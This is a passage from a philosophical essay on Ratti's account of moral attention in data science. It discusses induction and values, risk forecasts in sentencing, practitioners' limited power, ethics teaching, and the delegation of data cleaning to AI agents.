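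They show that forecasting is useful for crime control, but they offer no measurements of whether judges who see forecasts think less about desert. Their claim also fits the prediction of reoffending better than it fits machine learning in general, because it is the decision to predict reoffending that favours crime control. A model trained on past sentences could be used to warn a judge that she is about to punish someone far more harshly than others who committed the same crime, which would help a court that cares about desert.

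### An objection to the step from induction to values

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg thinks that some arguments from induction to values are too quick. *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) is mainly a response to Johnson, and Sterkenburg mentions Ratti's chapter on induction only in footnotes. In one, he says that the chapter expresses similar ideas and complains that this "purported philosophical lesson" has already reached a machine learning textbook.

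Johnson argues that data never settle an inductive conclusion, so every learning program needs canons. She adds that we cannot neatly separate epistemic canons, which help us find the truth, from social and political ones, because people's reasons for adopting a canon depend on their social context. Sterkenburg agrees that learning programs need assumptions beyond the data, but he denies that this alone shows that the assumptions depend on social or political values.

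His argument covers only the design of the learning algorithm, not the choice of problem or training data, or the decision to accept the finished model. He also treats fairness criteria as part of stating the problem. He divides the learning algorithm into a general rule and a set of assumptions about the subject.

One common rule is to pick, from a limited set of models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Theorists have proved that if the set is simple enough and the training data are plentiful, this rule will probably find a model almost as accurate as the best in the set. The proof assumes that all cases, past and future, come independently from the same source, but nothing else about that source. Designers in very different societies could all cite this proof as a reason to use the rule.

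The rule still needs a set of models to choose from, and no set works well for every problem. Designers can choose a set based on what they believe about the subject. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. They designed it around their belief that a detector for a local shape, if useful in one part of an image, would probably be useful in other parts. The training examples did not require this design, but the reason for it was a factual belief about images.

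Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is free of values, and he thinks that practical judgements are inevitable in it. For example, LeCun's team could not train their network by counting its mistakes, because the training method needed a smoother measure of error, so they used squared differences. Sterkenburg leaves open whether to group such judgements with ethical ones, and he admits that it may be impossible to separate the design of the algorithm from the choices made before it. In the abstract of his 2024 version, he said more bluntly that a general argument from underdetermination, the fact that data fit many models, did not warrant the conclusion that algorithms must be value-laden.

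His objection applies to anyone who infers moral values from induction alone. It also counts against a strong reading of the claim in *Who Is a Good Data Scientist?* (Graves and Ratti, 2022) that ethics and epistemology cannot be separated in data science. LeCun's reason for his design was epistemic, even though the decision to automate the reading of postal codes also had practical and social aims.

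But Ratti's account of responsibility does not depend on the inference that Sterkenburg attacks. Ratti and Graves call a technical act ethically relevant when it affects people's capabilities, whatever the motive behind it. Sterkenburg accepts that technical choices have such effects but, following Ward, considers this general claim trivially true and therefore uninteresting. Even if the general claim is trivial, specific instances of it need not be. A data scientist could easily fail to notice that this way of scoring defendants gives a high score to 240 harmless people in one group and only 80 in the other.

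On Ratti's account, a builder can be responsible for a technical choice even when the evidence settles which option is most accurate. Suppose the data proved that adding defendants' home addresses gives the most accurate forecasts. Adding them would still affect everyone who lives on certain streets, and the builder could still leave them out and accept a less accurate model. To hold her responsible, we need to know that her choice had effects, that she could have chosen differently, and that she could reasonably have foreseen those effects. The argument from induction shows how often builders have alternatives, but not what any particular builder could have foreseen.

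### Should anyone predict what people will do?

In his chapter on induction, Ratti resists the conclusion that a careful enough team could build an acceptable system for any purpose, even though all the choices discussed so far could in principle be made better. He thinks most work on the ethics of machine learning examines the canons and ignores the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

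Ratti finds this assumption harmless in genomics. It is harder to defend for predicting what people will do, since forecasters have missed events such as the 2008 financial crisis, though Ratti takes no side on how predictable people are. His main objection is ethical. People reflect on their past, regret some of it and plan to live differently. A tool like COMPAS estimates what a defendant will do from what similar people did. Ratti thinks this bypasses the defendant's own judgement of his past and erodes his freedom to an open future. A court could instead consider whether he regrets the crime, whether poverty led him to commit it and whether his plans are sincere. Ratti concludes that anyone who wants to promote this freedom should not use machine learning where it would distort people's agency, however well the builders chose their data and measures.

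One could reply that probabilistic forecasts leave people free. In the invented example, a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending, and 320 of the 800 people who received one did not reoffend. The forecast did not make the other 480 reoffend. A model needs only fairly stable patterns across many people, which can exist even if each person chooses freely, though Ratti sometimes writes as if the assumption of uniformity meant that people are bound to repeat the past.

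This reply answers the claim that prediction itself removes freedom, but it does not help a defendant whom a judge keeps in prison because of his score. He may be someone who would never have reoffended, but he has little chance to prove it in prison. His treatment depends on what other people did, and his own plans may have no effect on it. Ratti considers the response that judges also look at other things, and answers that these tools encourage people to treat a defendant's track record as the "objective" factor. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how much the tools change judges' decisions.

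A harder problem for Ratti is that judges use induction too. A judge who releases a man because his remorse seems sincere is relying on her experience of how remorseful people behave. If it is wrong to base someone's future on past patterns, her decision is wrong for the same reason. Ratti could say that the judge at least listened to the man's own account of what he wants to do. That is a good reason to give defendants a hearing, but it is separate from the argument about uniformity.

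His argument is also too broad if it covers every forecast about people. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients are likely to miss an appointment and offers them a lift. The hospital also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but the patients can refuse the lift, and those who accept can get to a doctor. By the standard of capabilities that Ratti uses elsewhere, this use of a forecast gives people more freedom. His case for not using a system is much stronger when a court uses a forecast to keep someone in prison.

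## How much one practitioner can be responsible for

A data scientist who wants to leave home addresses out of a risk score needs her employer's agreement. Even if she knows how to fix the problem, she may be new to the job and unable to risk losing it. Ratti's account is weakest here because it trains people to see moral problems, but an employee who sees one may lack the knowledge, authority or job security to act on it.

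### Above their pay grade

For *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Glasgow, Weaver (2026) interviewed nine practising data scientists from six countries. Most thought their organisation should be responsible for ethics. One said that ethical decisions felt "a little bit above your pay grade", and that someone with several projects can make only a limited effort. Another did not know whether a legal duty to store data "sensitively" allowed copying it to a laptop, and admitted to resolving such doubts by "the path of least resistance". A third had never seen an employer build ethics into the workflow.

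A few practitioners took the responsibility on themselves. One refused a client's request to keep re-running an analysis of brain activity until the result became statistically significant. But the same person attributed their habit of refusing partly to privilege. Their first boss would drop a client if an employee felt uncomfortable, and the practitioner had never had to worry about money.

Weaver concludes that an ethics of personal virtue puts too much responsibility on the individual and lets institutions avoid their share. Nine interviews can't show how common these experiences are. All nine interviewees came from Weaver's professional network and taught data science, so they had probably thought about training more than most of their colleagues.

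The interviews also give Ratti some support. The person who refused the client said they more often saw people fail to consider ethical issues at all than reason badly about them. Weaver agrees that recognising a moral problem is more basic than choosing the right response to it. The two difficulties may reinforce each other, since somebody who has learned that ethics is for more senior people to handle has little reason to keep looking for problems.

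### Choices that nobody else makes

Some technical decisions do belong to the data scientist. In *The virtuous smart city*, Lähteenoja and Karhu (2023) examined two projects in Helsinki. One used data on city services to find suitable paths into work for the long-term unemployed. The other sorted event listings so that small organisers would be as easy to find as those with large marketing budgets. The researchers describe the work in terms of phronesis, Aristotle's word for the practical judgement that finds the right balance in a particular situation.

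The data scientist had to make several choices without a formula, such as how heavily to anonymise personal data. Too little would expose people, and too much would remove the information that made the service useful. Another choice was whether an algorithm should prefer large groups, which give many people something roughly suitable, or small ones, which allow a closer fit for people with unusual needs. The data scientist also had to decide how much randomness to add so that rare items would occasionally appear among the suggestions.

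A manager who has never heard of a loss function, the measure of error that a program is designed to reduce, is unlikely to make such choices for her staff. The objection that data scientists lack power is therefore weak for settings that only they see, but much stronger for the decision to build a system or to sell it to a particular client. The scanned health records are an intermediate case. A data scientist can compare a sample of them with the clean records on her own, but somebody else probably decides whether she can spend the weeks needed to process all 2,000.

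Lähteenoja and Karhu, who had both worked for the city themselves, relied on three interviews with a single data scientist. A city that wants to serve its residents may also give employees more freedom to follow their conscience than a company that sells residents' data. The two researchers accept that an institution can stop people from acting on their judgement, and add that individual judgement matters most where an organisation has no process for turning its principles into practice, which they think is the usual situation. But such an organisation may also be the least likely to support an employee whose judgement causes a delay.

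### Humility and deliberation

Ratti and Graves raised part of the objection themselves in 2021, asking whether the training they proposed was realistic given how much a data scientist would need to know about the social side of healthcare. They answer that she should learn the basics of any field she works in. Someone who builds a system for schools, for example, should know what teachers do and what they struggle with. They also warn against designing a system in the abstract and then moving it from one setting to another because it is technically convenient.

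Ratti and Graves write that data scientists should be humble about what they know and recognise that they can't design these systems alone or always decide how to weigh one moral consideration against another. The people a system will affect should help decide how it works, and so should social scientists, who understand better how institutions shape people's lives.

The data scientist still has a job that the others cannot easily do. A social scientist may know that clinics in poor districts keep worse records, but not that the team is about to discard every scanned page. A patient may know that the clinic still sends faxes, but not that the format affects who ends up in the data. The data scientist can connect these facts to the line of code that discards the pages, if she has learned to look for such connections.

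This is a good answer to the worry about knowledge, but it mostly leaves open who has the authority to call the meeting, pay for the patients' time and accept a result that may delay the product. Ratti and Graves call the process "ideal" and leave it for another article. If the company holds no such meeting, a humble data scientist knows she should not decide alone, but the decision may then fall to a manager who has consulted nobody.

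### A course on self-driving cars

In 2024, Ferdman and Ratti added politics to the training. They imagine a computer scientist, Beth, and a philosopher, Tom, planning an ethics module with three dimensions for an engineering course on robotics.

The goal of the teaching is the ethical dimension. "Ethical" goes back to *ethos*, and students are meant to practise looking at technical objects from a moral point of view until this becomes characteristic of how they work.

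The moral dimension concerns how individuals act and how their actions affect other people. In one exercise, students design a data set for training a car to avoid accidents and look for links between the victims' ethnicity and other variables. They then build three predictive models, each using a different way to exclude race and the variables related to it, and compare the results.

Ferdman and Ratti also suggest a dilemma about training resources. Vision systems may be worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. The team can spend its resources on correcting this or on reducing accidents overall. Invented figures for a city of a million people make the conflict easier to see:

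| Pedestrians injured per year | Lighter-skinned (800,000 people) | Darker-skinned (200,000 people) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before extra training | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| After general training | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| After targeted training | 72 | 20 | 92 |

General training results in 16 fewer injuries a year than targeted training, but it leaves darker-skinned pedestrians more than three times as likely to be hurt as lighter-skinned ones. Targeted training almost closes that gap. An engineer with excellent moral attention would notice this tradeoff but might still have no right to make the choice for the whole city.

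The political dimension starts from that difficulty. It deals with institutions and social structures, and with how people should proceed when they disagree about what they ought to do. Beth and Tom might ask their students whether passengers and pedestrians should set some of the car's parameters, or whether an expert panel or a public vote should approve the engineers' choice.

The political dimension also covers harm that builds up across many harmless acts. Suppose every car moves slightly towards the cycle lane when it passes a lorry. One car adds hardly any risk, but a million cars following this rule every day shift a good deal of risk from drivers to cyclists. If most cyclists in the city cycle because they can't afford a car, the rule makes an existing disadvantage worse. Perhaps nobody who worked on the rule did anything blameworthy. This is related to what philosophers call the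 problem of many hands, where a group is responsible for an outcome but no single member is.

Ferdman and Ratti want students to develop a civic sensibility, the ability to see a moral problem in technical work as a question for a profession or a society to settle together. They contrast this with the ideal of a "heroic engineer" who is strong enough to handle any moral challenge alone. They admit that the political material is harder to connect to the technical content of a course. This is a drawback because the main attraction of Ratti's approach was its closeness to technical work.

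### Students who feel powerless

Ratti addresses the lack of power most directly in a statement he wrote with Ferdman for the website of SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education. In his half, he says that students may feel disenfranchised because they lack the political power to influence a situation. He takes an example from the philosopher Wessel Reijers, in which an employee of a company that wants to "move fast and break things" may know what she ought to do, but the organisation's structure prevents her from doing it.

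Ratti proposes two steps for giving such students a sense of agency. Students first learn to see that a technical situation calls for moral thought. Then they consider the situation at the level of society and identify what would have to change there. Both steps concern what students understand. They may leave the course more confident, but their employer could still dismiss them.

Ferdman's half of the statement is more practical. She mentions raising concerns with an employer, refusing to work for bad actors and taking collective steps against the culture of large technology companies. Collective action can succeed where one person would fail. In a 2018 case that Weaver also mentions, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But few data scientists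 have that many colleagues willing to protest with them.

So the political dimension identifies the right problem without solving it. Near the end of their paper, Ferdman and Ratti say that engineers share a responsibility to change employment relationships and harmful hierarchies in companies, but they do not explain how. Ratti and his co-authors also say little about the institutions that might help, such as unions, professional licensing or legal protection for whistleblowers, even though their theory shifts much of the responsibility to such institutions.

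### Taking care and taking the blame

The objection is weaker if we separate a duty to take care from blame for harm. People have the duty before anything goes wrong, and it requires them to do what someone in their position reasonably can. Blame comes after the harm and depends on how much a person knew and controlled.

Suppose the data scientist with the scanned records finds that they come mostly from poor neighbourhoods. She tells her manager, who decides to leave the records out anyway, and patients later miss care they needed. She did what her position allowed, so most of the blame belongs to the manager. Now suppose she never looked at the scans, and by luck the patients in them resemble everyone else. She has harmed nobody, but she has still been careless.

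Ratti's account is a good theory of the duty. Almost any data scientist can ask why some of the records are scans, and many can write the answer down where a manager will see it. Someone who then stays silent because she fears losing her job may have an excuse, but it gets weaker as the likely harm gets worse. At some point she may have to refuse to continue.

Ferdman and Ratti draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that blameless people can take part in an unjust structure. Young thought that such people share a responsibility to change it, and that how much each should do depends partly on their power and privilege. On that view, the executive who sets the deadline has a heavier duty than the data scientist who has to meet it. Ratti's training is mainly for data scientists, although the executive needs moral attention at least as much.

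### Whether the teaching works

Bezuidenhout and Ratti described in 2020 how the approach works at the CODATA-RDA summer schools, which began in 2016 for early-career researchers from low- and middle-income countries. Bezuidenhout designed the ethics part of the curriculum, which at that time had 3.5 hours of formal teaching. Two lectures introduced large issues, such as algorithmic bias. After the technical modules, students had 15-minute discussions of an ethical question connected to what they had just learned, using sticky notes, live votes or mind maps.

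The teachers hoped students would become more confident discussing ethics, see that they could act responsibly in their daily research, and find areas in which to do so. Bezuidenhout and Ratti do not report measuring any of these outcomes. The students were researchers, who may have more freedom than employees to choose their methods.

Evidence from similar teaching is more encouraging. Kopec and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of embedded values analysis modules in computer science education*, studied a programme at Northeastern University in the United States that places ethics modules inside ordinary computer science courses. They found that the modules had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes and that students felt better prepared for the ethical side of their careers afterwards.

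This supports teaching ethics inside technical courses, but it does not test Ratti's theory. A student can care more about ethics and feel well prepared, and still start with the clean records because the deadline is on Friday. To measure moral attention, researchers could give former students a messy data set some months later, without mentioning ethics, and count how many ask what happened to the missing patients. A second test could show whether that attention persists when a supervisor tells them to ignore the problem.

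### When an AI agent prepares the data

All this assumes that a person does the technical work. In *Phronesis and Automated Science* (2020), Ratti argued that machine learning could not make science automatic, at least in biology. He used Aristotle's distinction between *techne*, the knowledge of rules and standards for making a product, and *phronesis*, a kind of judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. He wrote that computer scientists tend to think of their work as *techne* but also need something like *phronesis* at each stage of an analysis. He argued that this judgement depends on our biological constitution, which computers lack.

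The first argument has a gap, because a skill that resists rules may still be open to automation. Today's AI systems learn much of what they do from examples and feedback, without anyone writing down the rules. Ratti's account of moral training makes this objection harder to dismiss, since he thinks people also acquire judgement through guided practice. The argument from biology might show that machines do not do science as we do, but they could still reach sound results in their own way.

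In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to the case Ratti had in mind. AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. This fits Ratti's view that technical skill is not enough for good science. But the test covered only two questions, and these agents' failure can't show that no machine will ever have the necessary judgement. The study also assessed the quality of research, not the ability to notice who might get hurt.

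Suppose the data scientist on the hospital project gives the records to an AI agent and asks for a clean data set by the evening. The agent may drop the scans within minutes, and she may see only a table of 8,000 patients. She is less to blame for an exclusion she could not reasonably have known about. But she still has a duty to take care, because she chose to delegate the work and can ask for a list of every record the agent removed, with the reasons. She could also tell the agent to look for affected groups, and it might keep at this longer than a tired employee would. Somebody would still have to decide whether the 2,000 excluded patients are worth another week of work, and that person should be able to explain the decision to those patients.

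Delegating technical work to agents causes another problem for Ratti and Graves, who expect people to learn moral attention by doing that work beside someone more experienced. A newcomer who has never cleaned a data set may not know which deletions to worry about. If agents do the cleaning, she will have to practise another way, perhaps by reviewing an agent's log with a senior colleague and asking which patients each deletion removed from the data.
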